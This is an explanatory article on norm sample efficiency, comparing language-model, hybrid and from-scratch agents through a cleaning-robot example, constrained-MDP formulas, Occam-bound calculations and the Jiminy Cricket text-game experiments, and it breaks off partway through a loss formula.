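# Comparing how many examples language-model agents and agents trained from scratch need to learn a norm

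## What are the two kinds of agent, and what does it mean to learn a norm?

Norm sample efficiency measures how few examples an artificial agent needs before it keeps to a rule of behaviour while still doing its task. The examples may be demonstrations by someone who follows the rule, corrections from a person, or penalties after a violation. Researchers compare two main kinds of agent. A language-model agent takes its actions from a model that was trained on a very large body of text, and often images, before it starts the task. An agent trained from scratch starts with random numbers in its network and learns only from the environment, demonstrations or feedback at hand. Human writing contains many rules about privacy, queues and property, so one would expect the language-model agent to need fewer examples. It is hard to establish how many fewer because few studies test both kinds of agent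 on the same norm.

The example throughout is a cleaning robot in an office building. Its task is to vacuum every room by the end of the shift, and the norm is that it must not enter a room while someone is inside.

### Reinforcement learning and pretraining

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment (for the robot, its own position, the dirty floors and the people nearby), takes an action such as moving or waiting, and receives a reward, a number that scores the immediate result. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ. Many algorithms use Q-values, where the Q-value of an action in a state is the return the agent can expect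 if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. An agent that knew the exact Q-values of the best policy could act optimally by always taking the action with the highest value. Real environments have too many states for a table of Q-values, so a deep Q-network, or DQN, estimates them with a neural network. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) identifies the actions an agent avoids by their low Q-values. A robot that has learned the office norm this way has a low Q-value for crossing the threshold when someone is inside.

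Language models, by contrast, start with pretraining, in which developers train a network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous corpus. The network learns a good deal about how people behave and what they object to. Vision-language models also process images, and vision-language-action models generate actions as well. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) count vision-language-action models among the prominent recent designs for robots in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*.

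Prompting means writing the task, the observation and any instructions into the model's input (its context). If the context also contains examples and the model adapts its output to them, this is called in-context learning, and the model's weights do not change. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on a smaller set of examples. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

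The context determines which examples a language model can use. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which a newcomer must work out the hidden norm of a simulated community. Each language model received the previous ten steps, its own reasoning and a lasting record of the violations it had observed. It could no longer see compliant behaviour from more than ten steps earlier, except for whatever it had already written into its stated belief about the norm.

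### Three kinds of agent

The robot trained from scratch starts with no concept of a room, a person or an interruption. It has to learn to drive and vacuum from the same experience that teaches it where not to go. Each norm sample, a single piece of evidence about the norm, reaches it as training data. If an operator records herself steering the robot past occupied rooms, behaviour cloning trains the policy to copy her action in each recorded state. If the robot instead receives a penalty in its reward whenever it walks in on someone, the Q-value of entering gradually falls. Either way, each sample changes the robot's weights slightly and mostly affects what it does in states similar to the one where the sample occurred. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out a further weakness of behaviour cloning: once a prediction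 error takes the robot off the operator's path, more errors tend to follow.

A language-model agent in the same building can already infer from a closed door, voices and a calendar entry that there is a meeting it should not disturb, though it may not act on that inference. It receives norm samples in its context or through fine-tuning, and one remark ("not while people are in there") may cover every room. *OopsieRecover* (2026), a method for correcting robots that run on vision-language-action models, makes use of this. A vision-language model proposes principles that could explain a person's interventions, and the method tests each principle against those interventions, then keeps or refines it. The robot's own model needs no retraining. Earlier interactive methods mostly treat corrections as further state-action pairs to copy, so the robot's ability to generalise depends on collecting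 enough corrections in similar states.

Hybrid agents combine the two. Reinforcement learning trains the policy, while a pretrained language model proposes, filters or scores the actions. In *BEE* (2026), a frozen vision-language-action model proposes an action, which the learning policy takes as an extra input. When a person steps in, the robot executes the person's action instead of its own. The corrected step goes into both the general store of experience and a separate store of demonstrations, and every training batch draws equally from the two. If a person objected at the office door in this way, the correction would train the policy but leave the pretrained model unchanged. The number of corrections such a robot needs therefore depends on both what the frozen model already proposes and how fast the policy learns, and the total alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

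### What a norm is

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, start from classification. A community labels some behaviours as punishable, its members punish those behaviours, and people who can predict the punishment avoid them. Li and colleagues express the classification as a function. In its simplest form, for a norm n,

w(s, a, s′) = 1 if n permits the transition from state s, through action a, to state s′, and 0 if the transition is a violation.

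For the cleaning robot, w is 0 exactly when a person is in a room and the robot is outside it in s, and the robot is inside that room in s′. One of the fifty norms that Li and colleagues wrote is similar, allowing at most one agent to occupy a marked zone. Writing a norm out this way also shows which cases it doesn't cover. A robot that is already vacuuming when someone walks in has not violated this norm, so a designer who wants the robot to leave has to add a second rule.

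The definition excludes the task reward, so w is 0 for entering an occupied room, even though that may be the quickest way to finish the floor. The definition also covers only actions that the agent can take, because an agent has a norm to learn only where it can violate that norm. If every door locked itself while the room was in use, the robot would stay out even if it had not learned the norm. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) calls this regimentation, which makes violation impossible by construction, and contrasts it with enforcement, which detects violations and sanctions them.

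Some norms depend on more than one transition. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) defines a norm over an agent's whole history of states and actions, so it can cover obligations as well as prohibitions. A prohibition forbids some effect at all times. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. In the paper's simulated orchard, for example, an agent in the role of cleaner who finds the river more than 30% polluted must clean it within 20 steps. The transition function above can express the same obligation if the state includes the number of steps left.

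### The constrained decision problem

Task and norm together make up a constrained Markov decision process, a formalism that *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) credits to Altman (1999). A reward r scores the task and a separate cost c scores whatever the agent should avoid. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) defines the cost over transitions, which suits a norm directly: set c = 1 − w, so that each violation costs 1. The agent then needs the policy π that solves

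maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

subject to E[ Σ c(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ] ≤ d,

where both sums run over the steps t of an episode, both expectations assume that the agent follows π, and d is the number of violations per episode that the designer will tolerate on average. Many versions discount the cost as well, which makes late violations count for less. With d = 0 the constraint is hard and the policy may never violate the norm. A larger d makes it soft, and then the average can hide a good deal. A limit of 0.1 admits a robot that intrudes once in every ten shifts. It equally admits one that behaves perfectly for 99 shifts and intrudes ten times in the hundredth.

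In practice, an agent often receives a norm as a penalty subtracted from its reward. Li and colleagues, for example, define their newcomer's reward as the task reward minus a fixed amount for each sanction. Liu and colleagues give a small example of how a penalty and a constraint can lead to different behavior. The route through an occupied room earns 10, the detour earns 9, and the demonstrators always take the detour. Either a constraint against entering the room or a penalty of 1.5, which brings the direct route down to 8.5, would explain their choice. A robot that learned the constraint and a robot that learned the penalty would both take the detour in this building. In a building where the detour earns only 8, the robot with the constraint would still take it, but the robot with the penalty would go through the room, which earns 8.5.

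### Why task success does not show compliance

A robot that ignores people will still finish its floors, probably sooner than a considerate one. Li and colleagues build their test episodes so that the shortest path to the goal always breaks the norm. A planner that ignores the norm can therefore complete every task without ever complying. In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) tested language-model planners on less contrived simulations of everyday scenes, and the planners still reached the goal far more often than they respected the unstated norm.

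Compliance alone is no better as a measure. A robot that never leaves its charging dock enters no occupied room, so w equals 1 at every step, which is a perfect record. Li and colleagues class eleven norms as procedure, such as moving only on even-numbered turns, and ten of them explicitly exempt an agent that waits. Obligations are harder to satisfy by doing nothing, since an idle agent breaks a duty to clean as soon as the deadline passes. A rising compliance rate during training may therefore mean either that the agent is learning the norm or that it has stopped trying to do the task.

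Both benchmarks deal with this by reporting joint success, the share of episodes in which the agent completes the task with no violation. Over N episodes,

joint success = (1/N) Σ gᵢ vᵢ,

where gᵢ is 1 if the agent completed the task in episode i, and vᵢ is 1 if it committed no violation there. The order of events does not matter. A robot that cuts across an occupied room and then cleans every floor beautifully scores 0 for that shift.

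### Demonstrations, corrections and sanctions

In the office, a demonstration is a recording of an operator who cleans the floor and skips the occupied rooms. A correction responds to the robot's own action, as when someone blocks it at the door, takes over the controls or tells it to wait. A sanction is a visible penalty for a violation, so a newcomer can learn from one imposed on somebody else. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell count mockery, criticism and exclusion as forms of human punishment. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, a red X marks the offender for one step, and the whole community can see it.

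All three leave room for doubt about the rule. The operator in the recording skips room 4 at ten in the morning, perhaps because it is occupied, already clean or always off limits. Liu and colleagues describe this as a general problem, since different constraints can explain the same demonstrations equally well. A common remedy is to prefer the smallest set of constraints that accounts for the behaviour. Detours help most in identifying the rule, because an operator who takes a longer route gives something up, and the constraint has to explain why.

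*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) describes methods that treat a correction as part of a demonstration, as a preference for the corrected behaviour over nearby alternatives, or as information conveyed by when the person intervened. Some methods also learn from the absence of intervention. If a supervisor watches a robot enter three empty rooms and stops it at the fourth, the robot has received four pieces of information, but a log of corrections will record only the last. A sanction identifies a particular transition as impermissible, which no demonstration of good behaviour does, but the robot still has to work out whether the reason was the room, the hour or the person inside.

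*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) models all such signals as choices among alternatives that reveal something about the person's aims. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) use this model to compare how much each form of feedback narrows down an unknown reward function. With five queries, demonstrations narrowed it most, because each one rules out many alternatives at once, while a correction, an emergency stop or a comparison between two trajectories adds a single constraint. With unlimited data, comparisons narrowed it most. They studied rewards, and norms may behave somewhat differently, but their results are a good reason not to treat ten demonstrations and ten corrections as equal evidence.

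### Recall, inference and obedience

A report that an agent has "learned a norm" may refer to any of three abilities. One is recall, which means following a norm that the agent's earlier training covered, even when nobody mentions it. For example, the robot is told only to "clean the third floor" and stays out of the meeting. Zhao and colleagues test for recall with scenes that show the relevant evidence and instructions that leave out the norm. One of their eleven task types concerns private rooms.

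Inference means working out an unknown norm from norm samples, and it does not require a language model. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan built agents that start with a low prior belief in every candidate norm and observe what others do. When others pass up an apparent benefit, the agents raise the probability of norms that would explain it. Inference is harder to test in a language model because the norm may have appeared in the model's training data. Experimenters therefore use arbitrary norms invented for the experiment, as Li and colleagues did.

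Obedience means complying with a stated rule. Zhao and colleagues measure it by rerunning the same scenes with two kinds of cue, one that names only a broad category, such as traffic rules, and one that spells out the specific rule. The scene, goal and available actions stay fixed, so any change in compliance must come from the cue or from chance. Li and colleagues similarly give one model the true norm at the start, to see how many failures remain when it doesn't have to infer the norm.

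An agent trained from scratch has no reading to recall, and it can't use a stated rule unless its designer translates the rule into a cost function or trains the agent to follow instructions. Its compliance has to come from norm samples. A language-model agent can recall a norm from its reading, follow a stated rule, or infer the rule from norm samples, and a single score may mix these abilities. If the robot keeps out of occupied rooms on its first shift, it has needed no norm samples, and we still don't know how quickly it would learn a rule it had never read about. If it still intrudes after ten corrections, it may have failed to infer the rule, or it may have inferred the rule but given priority to cleaning the floors.

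## How are the examples counted, and how many should prior knowledge save?

A count of norm samples means little without a target level of compliance. After ten corrections, one robot might intrude on fewer than one shift in ten, while another might stop intruding altogether. To compare agents, an experimenter has to fix the target and then decide what counts as one sample.

### Norm sample efficiency

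Let V(n) be the agent's violation rate after n norm samples, meaning the share of test episodes with at least one violation. Let G(n) be its task success, the share of test episodes in which it completes the task. For a violation limit v and a success floor g, norm sample efficiency is

n* = the smallest n at which V(n) ≤ v and G(n) ≥ g.

A smaller n* means a more efficient agent. The success floor g excludes agents that avoid violations by doing nothing, such as a robot that never leaves its dock. An agent that meets both the success floor and the violation limit v completes at least g − v of its episodes without a violation, which is 85% when g = 0.9 and v = 0.05.

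The ratio between two agents is

R = n* of the agent trained from scratch / n* of the language-model agent,

so R = 20 means that the agent trained from scratch needed twenty times as many norm samples. The ratio is undefined if the language-model agent meets the target with no samples at all. If one agent never meets the target, the experiment yields only a bound, such as "more than 1,000 samples".

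A learning curve plots V(n) and G(n) against n and shows more than a single ratio can. Its left end, V(0), is the zero-shot starting point, which depends on the agent's prior. The slope shows how quickly the agent learns from there, and a good start does not guarantee a steep slope. Here are invented violation rates for two cleaning robots that both vacuum well throughout:

| Norm samples | 0 | 10 | 50 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
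|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model robot | 20% | 8% | 7% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Robot trained from scratch | 90% | 80% | 45% | 9% | 4% | 1% |

With a limit of 10%, the language-model robot needs 10 samples and the robot trained from scratch needs 200, so the ratio R is 20. With a limit of 5%, the robot trained from scratch needs 500 samples, and the language-model robot doesn't meet the limit within 1,000. The curves cross between 200 and 500 samples, so which robot needs fewer samples depends on whether the limit is above or below the level where they cross. With a limit of 25%, the language-model robot needs no samples, so R is undefined.

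An agent may also do harm by violating the norm while it learns. If each sample in the table is one supervised shift and the rates change linearly between the tested counts, the robot trained from scratch intrudes during about 74 of its 200 shifts before reaching the 10% limit, and the language-model robot during one or two of its ten. Learning from recorded demonstrations avoids these violations because the robot isn't acting. Learning from sanctions on the robot's own behaviour makes them unavoidable, since every sanction follows a violation and n is then the number of violations.

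### Why the units do not convert

Researchers count norm samples in whatever unit their method uses. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, used 50 recorded demonstrations, or about 50,000 transitions, from simulated robots for each task. Kalweit, Werling and Huegle (2020), in *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints*, taught a simulated car to change lanes from the equivalent of 30 minutes of driving. Half an hour on an empty road would include far fewer moments when a rule held the driver back than half an hour in dense traffic.

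The units cannot be converted at a fixed rate because they carry different amounts of information about the norm. A labelled action answers one yes-or-no question, so it can supply at most one bit. A trajectory of 1,000 steps may supply much more, or nothing if no room was occupied that day. An environment step, the usual unit in reinforcement learning, gives no information about the norm unless feedback comes with it. A sentence of correction may be enough to teach a language model the norm, but a robot that has never learned any words cannot use it.

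Two demonstrations of equal length can differ greatly in how much they teach. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) learn about an unknown obstacle only from the steps where the demonstrator presses against it and could have taken a shorter path if it weren't there. Their algorithm estimates the obstacle's boundary, finds a point where the estimate is most uncertain, and requests a demonstration whose start and goal should force the path against that point. For a simulated drone and an hourglass-shaped obstacle, the algorithm misclassified 0.8% of test points as safe or unsafe, compared with 5.8% for a version that picked starts and goals at random. A supervisor who wants to teach the office norm efficiently should therefore record the robot's route on a morning full of meetings, when the norm is likely to change that route.

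The demonstrator's body also matters. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) show in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that inferring constraints from safe demonstrations recovers the states from which failure is inevitable. This set is larger than the set of failures themselves, and it depends on how the demonstrating system moves. If the demonstrations came from a heavy robot that brakes slowly, the learned constraint would include the stretch of corridor where that robot can no longer stop before the door. A lighter robot using the same constraint would avoid that stretch unnecessarily, so it would benefit from some demonstrations of its own.

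### What a prior should save

An agent that already considers the right norm plausible should need less evidence for it. The Occam bound, a standard result in learning theory, estimates how much less. Suppose that an agent chooses among candidate rules and gives each one a prior weight, with the weights adding up to at most 1. It receives n labelled cases, each a situation marked as a violation or as permitted, and outputs a rule that agrees with all of them. Let p be the weight of the true rule. If

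n ≥ (1/ε)(ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the rule it outputs misclassifies at most a fraction ε of new cases.

The proof of this bound counts a rule as bad if it gets more than a fraction ε of cases wrong. A bad rule agrees with n independent cases with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is no more than e^(−εn). *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) adds this up over all the rules in a class C and obtains n ≥ (1/ε) ln(|C|/δ), which is the bound above with equal weights p = 1/|C|. For unequal weights, *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) divides δ, the allowed probability of failure, among the rules in proportion to their weights. A bad rule h with weight p(h) may then agree with all n cases with probability at most p(h)δ, and e^(−εn) falls to that level once n reaches (1/ε)(ln(1/p(h)) + ln(1/δ)). These probabilities add up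 to at most δ over all the rules.

This argument uses the weight of the rule that the agent outputs, as does *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound* (2013). Using the true rule's weight, p, instead requires assuming that the agent outputs the rule with the highest weight among those that fit the cases. The true rule always fits, so the output then has weight at least p.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound gives these numbers:

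| Prior weight of the true rule | Labelled cases that suffice |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 37 |
| 1/50 | 70 |
| 2⁻²⁰ (about one in a million) | 169 |

The middle row would fit an agent that knew all fifty norms in NormGym and considered them equally likely. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) points out that picking one rule out of a class takes a number of bits, or yes-or-no answers, equal to log₂ of the number of rules. The last row's weight of 2⁻²⁰ therefore corresponds to a rule that takes 20 bits to single out. Each additional bit adds (ln 2)/ε cases, or about seven.

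Prior knowledge saves fewer examples than one might guess. An agent that gives the true rule even odds needs 37 cases, while an agent that gives it one chance in a million needs 169, or 4.6 times as many. Tightening the accuracy target from ε = 0.1 to ε = 0.01 has a larger effect, raising the three numbers to 369, 691 and 1,686. For the ratio to reach 100 at ε = 0.1, the less informed agent would need about 3,700 cases, which would require it to give the true rule a weight of roughly 2⁻⁵³⁰. An experiment that finds a hundredfold advantage has therefore either compared a language model with an agent that had almost no chance of considering the rule, or measured something besides the choice of a rule.

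These numbers hold only if the cases are independent draws from the situations in which the agent will later operate. Consecutive steps of one shift are not independent, because a meeting that has begun will usually occupy the room for the next hour. The cases must also be labelled, whereas demonstrations show only permitted behaviour. Finally, *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* stresses that the experimenter must fix the weights before seeing the cases, so nobody may conclude from a model's quick success that its p was 1/2.

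The bound also gives a sufficient number of examples, which can be well above the number needed. Suppose only two rules remain, and they disagree on a tenth of all situations. With 29 random cases, the agent has a 95% chance of seeing at least one on which the rules disagree, but one case is enough if the experimenter chooses it for that purpose.

### What the bound leaves out

The agent in the Occam bound already has a list of rules and can recognise the situations they refer to. A robot trained from scratch still has to explore the building and learn to detect people and to vacuum, and some of this may use up norm samples. A randomly initialised network doesn't contain a list of norms. Its training makes some functions easier to reach than others, and "a person is in the room", as a function of raw pixels, may start with a weight far below one in a million.

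A learner can fail to find the rule even when the data are sufficient. In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025), a pretrained language model proposes up to five short programs that could explain 100 labelled examples, and the procedure keeps the program that makes the fewest errors on another 100. One task is to tell whether ten unknown positions in a string of 100 binary digits contain an odd number of ones. There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose the positions, so with equal weights the Occam bound gives 335 examples at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. GPT-5-Thinking, proposing programs with the help of software tools, solved the task perfectly from the 200 examples. A small network trained from random weights on 100,000 examples fitted them perfectly but got 50.7% of test cases right, which is chance level.

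A guess with nine of the ten positions right does no better than a coin toss, so gradient training gets no signal that it is getting close. For one kind of gradient training with limited numerical precision, Singhal and colleagues prove that the number of fresh examples must grow with the square root of the number of candidate rules, whereas the Occam bound grows only with the logarithm of that number.

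Pretraining did not always help. Pretrained models with one to two billion parameters, fine-tuned on the same 200 examples, also stayed near chance on this task. When GPT-5-Thinking had to label new strings directly instead of writing a program, it scored 79%, even with its tools. A weaker model that proposed programs without tools mostly failed too. This is a direct comparison on identical tasks, but the models differ in size and none of the tasks is a norm. Most norms are also easier to learn by gradient training than these tasks, because a robot that avoids half the occupied rooms already does better than one that avoids none. The experiment does show that a prior can save very many examples if the learning method uses it.

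### Inferring a constraint from compliant demonstrations

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning uses recordings of demonstrators complying with a norm to infer what they avoid. It usually assumes that the learner knows the task reward and can practise in a simulator. Liu and colleagues describe the procedure as a loop. The robot first plans the best route without constraints, which goes through the meeting. None of the operator's recorded routes enter that room, so the algorithm marks it as forbidden and the robot plans again. If the new route passes through another place the operator avoided, the algorithm marks that too, and the loop continues until the robot's behaviour matches the recordings.

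An early version, Scobee and Sastry's *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), makes the inference explicit. It assumes that a demonstrator takes a trajectory with probability proportional to e^R, where R is the trajectory's total reward, and never takes a forbidden one. For N demonstrations ξ₁ to ξ_N that all respect a constraint C,

P(demonstrations | C) = e^(R(ξ₁) + … + R(ξ_N)) / Z(C)^N,

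where Z(C) is the sum of e^R over all the trajectories that C permits. If any demonstration breaks C, the probability is zero. The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the most tempting alternatives without ruling out anything the demonstrator did. The algorithm starts with no constraints and adds them one at a time. It needs flawless demonstrators, because a single recording of the operator crossing an occupied room would eliminate the true norm.

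In the earlier example, the route through the occupied room is worth 10 and the detour around it is worth 9. Without a norm, the operator would take the detour with probability e⁹/(e⁹ + e¹⁰), or about 0.27, whereas with the norm she always takes it. Each recorded detour therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the norm by 1/0.27, or about 3.7. To become 95% sure that the norm exists, an agent with a prior of 1/2 needs three such demonstrations, an agent with a prior of 1/50 needs six, and an agent with a prior of 2⁻²⁰ needs thirteen. The last agent needs about 4.3 times as many as the first, which is close to the ratio from the Occam bound. If the detour were worth only 5, each demonstration would multiply the odds by about 149, and if the room were empty, the recording would leave the odds unchanged.

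Scobee and Sastry give every constraint the same prior weight. So does *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which used a neural network to extend their approach to continuous movements. A designer could instead give "occupied rooms" more weight than "rooms with even numbers", and a language model could in principle supply such weights.

Zhang and colleagues come close to measuring how much prior knowledge helps. In one of their tasks, a simulated two-legged runner must not move back past position −3. When they specified that the constraint was a limit on position, so that the algorithm had only the number to learn, it estimated −2.98 from a single demonstration. The same method was less accurate for a simulated four-legged robot, estimating the same limit as −2.05. When the algorithm had to represent the constraint with a neural network and had no hint about its form, they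 gave it 50 demonstrations, and the runner trained with the learned constraint still violated the limit in about 54 of every 1,000 steps. They did not test whether fewer than 50 would have worked as well, so the difference between 1 and 50 does not measure how many demonstrations prior knowledge saved.

Demonstrations are also only part of the data an agent learns from. Yue, Li and Liu (2024) note in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that existing algorithms collect further samples from an interactive environment. The robot that repeatedly replans its route has to try the routes somewhere, and if it does so in a real office, it will disturb people. A study that reports ten demonstrations may also have used millions of simulated steps.

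### Testing whether the demonstrations suffice

Most of these algorithms return a constraint no matter how few demonstrations they receive. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that lets the user set a confidence level, say 80%, and aims for a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability. A network compares each possible trajectory with the demonstrations and estimates how acceptable it is and how uncertain that estimate is. The algorithm then uses a pessimistic value from the range of plausible estimates. With few demonstrations the uncertainty is large, so the algorithm forbids a lot and the agent earns little reward. More demonstrations allow a looser constraint and a better policy.

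This leads to a yes-or-no test. The user specifies a confidence level and a minimum reward, and if the trained policy falls short of that reward, there are too few demonstrations. The test has the same structure as the definition of n*, with one condition on compliance and another on the task. Like n*, its result depends on the thresholds. When Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues raised the required reward for a simulated walking robot from 1,000 to 2,000, the minimum number of demonstrations also rose.

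Their experiments used 100, 200 and 300 demonstrations at 80% confidence, and 150 when they varied the confidence from 30% to 90%. An episode of the walking task lasts up to 1,000 steps, so 300 demonstrations can contain up to 300,000 actions. The walking robot's violation rate eventually fell below 20% with all three counts, and its reward rose with the number of demonstrations. In a pole-balancing task, violations stayed high even with 300 demonstrations. The method assumes that the demonstrators make no mistakes and that the reward is known, and it can't guarantee a policy free of violations.

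The walking robot and the two-legged runner in the same experiments had the same simple norm, which was to stay on one side of a line at −3. Those experiments used 100 to 300 demonstrations for each robot, whereas Zhang and colleagues used one. This comparison draws on separate studies with different simulations. The one with more demonstrations added random noise to the movements, and only Zhang and colleagues told their algorithm in advance what kind of rule to look for.

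## In text games, how far does a language model's moral knowledge replace norm feedback?

In a text adventure game, the player reads a description of a scene, types a command such as "open window" and reads what happens next. Since everything is in words, a model trained on human writing can score an action before the agent takes it. Between 2021 and 2023, several groups built hybrid agents that played these games using norms from a language model. Those language models were far weaker than today's, so the numbers are out of date. One study is still useful because it ran the same agent twice, once with moral judgements from a language model and once with the true labels from the games.

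### The Jiminy Cricket games

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, labelled morally good and bad actions in 25 Infocom text adventures. Their annotators spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code to mark these actions. Each label records whether the action is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how severe it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Killing a person has severity 3, theft 2 and trespassing 1, and a failed attempt counts one point less, down to a minimum of 1. The labels ignore justifications, so an action with a bad aspect counts as bad even if the player had a good reason for it.

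These norms often conflict with the games' scoring. In walkthroughs by human experts, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were labeled immoral. An agent that learns only from the score therefore has an incentive to steal and kill.

Hendrycks and colleagues measure immorality as the total severity of an agent's harmful actions towards others in one episode, and completion as the percentage of the remaining score that the agent collects. Each agent played every game from five starting points spread along the expert walkthrough, and trained for up to 15,000 steps from each, with at most 100 actions per episode.

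The baseline agent, CALM, had no norm signal. It used GPT-2, an early language model, to propose a few plausible commands at each step, after fine-tuning it on transcripts of people playing other text games. A Q-network learned from the game's score which command to choose. Because GPT-2 proposes the commands, even this baseline is a hybrid agent. The experiment directly compares two sources of norm information for one hybrid agent but includes no agent trained from scratch.

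### Filtering actions and penalising them

The researchers tried two ways of using a moral judgement. The first, policy shaping, changes the choice of action directly. For a command a in a context c (the text the agent has just read), the agent replaces its Q-value with

Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − k · 1[f(a) > τ],

where f(a) is a classifier's score for how immoral the command is, τ is a threshold, and the bracket equals 1 if the score exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. They set k to 10. The agent chooses each command with probability proportional to e^Q′, so a flag divides a command's weight by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. In practice this is a ban. If every proposed command is flagged, however, they all lose 10 and the probabilities stay the same, so the agent commits a violation even with a perfect classifier.

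The second way, reward shaping, subtracts 0.5 from the reward after each immoral action. Like any penalty, it comes only after the violation, and a violation that earns more than 0.5 still yields a net gain. But unlike a filter, it can take into account the action's actual consequences.

The classifier was RoBERTa-large, a language model fine-tuned on ETHICS, a collection of everyday scenarios with moral labels. Its input was the word "I", the command and a full stop, with no description of the scene. For the cleaning robot, the input would be "I enter room 4." whether or not there was a meeting inside, so this kind of filter could not enforce the office norm. It works better for actions like murder, which sound bad in almost any scene.

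These are the averages over all 25 games:

| Norm signal | Use | Immorality | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Classifier | Reward penalty | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Classifier | Filter | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| True labels | Reward penalty | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| True labels | Filter | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The classifier filter cut immorality by 39%, from 3.13 to 1.90. The paper's text reports a 64% reduction, roughly what dividing the difference by the smaller number instead of the larger gives. It also reports a fall from 0.054 to 0.040 as 34%, when it is 26%, and an improvement in 23 of the 25 games, when the results for individual games show 22.

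The agent with the classifier filter learned its norms without any game labels, whereas the agent with true labels and a penalty had all its actions labelled. Those two agents also use the signal differently, so it is fairer to compare the classifier with true labels within each method. The classifier achieved 41% of the reduction that true labels achieved when both were used as filters, and 52% when both were used as penalties. By this measure, the moral knowledge of a 2021 language model replaced about half of the norm feedback.

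The classifier still needed some moral labels from the games to set its threshold, τ. The researchers generated 100 commands at each step of the expert walkthroughs, looked up which were immoral, and chose the threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the permitted ones. When they subtracted an amount proportional to the raw score instead of using a threshold, immorality rose to 2.42 and completion fell to 3.08%.

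The researchers measured the figure of 0.13 with the filter still on, so it describes an agent whose every option is checked against the true labels. It doesn't show how the agent would behave if the labels were taken away.

A filter also works from the first step of training. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the agent with the classifier filter behaved less immorally than the baseline throughout training, so such a prior avoids some of the harm that agents do while they learn.

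All of these agents collected less than 4% of the score, and an agent that gets stuck near the start has few chances to act immorally. The expert walkthroughs collected the full score with an average immorality of 14.12, and only the one for the detective game *Deadline* contained no violations. Joint success would therefore be close to zero for both the agents and the experts.

### Can the labels be trusted?

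The "true labels" are less certain than the name suggests. When two of the original annotators independently labelled 42 scenarios, they agreed on the broad category every time and on the full label, including severity, 95% of the time. Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, then had crowd workers judge 210 labelled situations, five workers to each, and showed them the 15 turns that led up to each situation.

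| What the crowd workers' judgements were compared on | Agreement with the game label |
|---|---|
| Whether the action is morally relevant at all | 81% |
| Valence (good or bad) | 67% |
| Valence and target | 50% |
| Valence, target and severity | 24% |

The task partly explains the difference. The annotators applied a shared set of rules to the source code, while the crowd workers read a story and judged the action in context. The workers also disagreed with each other. Pairs of workers gave overlapping answers on valence 83% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), was only 0.30 for valence and 0.17 for the full label.

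A classifier that had learned ordinary people's moral judgements perfectly would therefore still be scored as making some errors in these games. The estimate that the classifier replaced about half of the feedback may understate how much it had learned about morality, because the crowd might have agreed with some of its "errors". The check could not find violations that the annotators had missed, because the workers saw only situations that already had a label.

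### Building the norm into the proposals

Ammanabrolu and colleagues dropped severity from their main measure because of these results. They also built an agent, GALAD, that applies moral knowledge earlier, by training the language model to propose fewer immoral commands. Hendrycks and colleagues had filtered out such commands after GPT-2 proposed them.

The moral knowledge comes from Delphi, a model with 11 billion parameters that had learned from 1.7 million human judgements about everyday situations. Running a model of that size at every step of the game would have been too slow. The researchers therefore used it once, before any game began, to score the training data for a much smaller command generator with 117 million parameters. The data were about 687,000 pairs of a game situation and a command, drawn from games outside the benchmark. Normally, a generator trains on each pair with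 the loss

L(c, a) = −log P(a | c),

which is large when the generator gives a low probability to the command in the transcript. GALAD multiplies this by Delphi's doubt that the command is bad:

L_GALAD(c, a) = λ (1 − P_bad(c, a)) · L(c, a),

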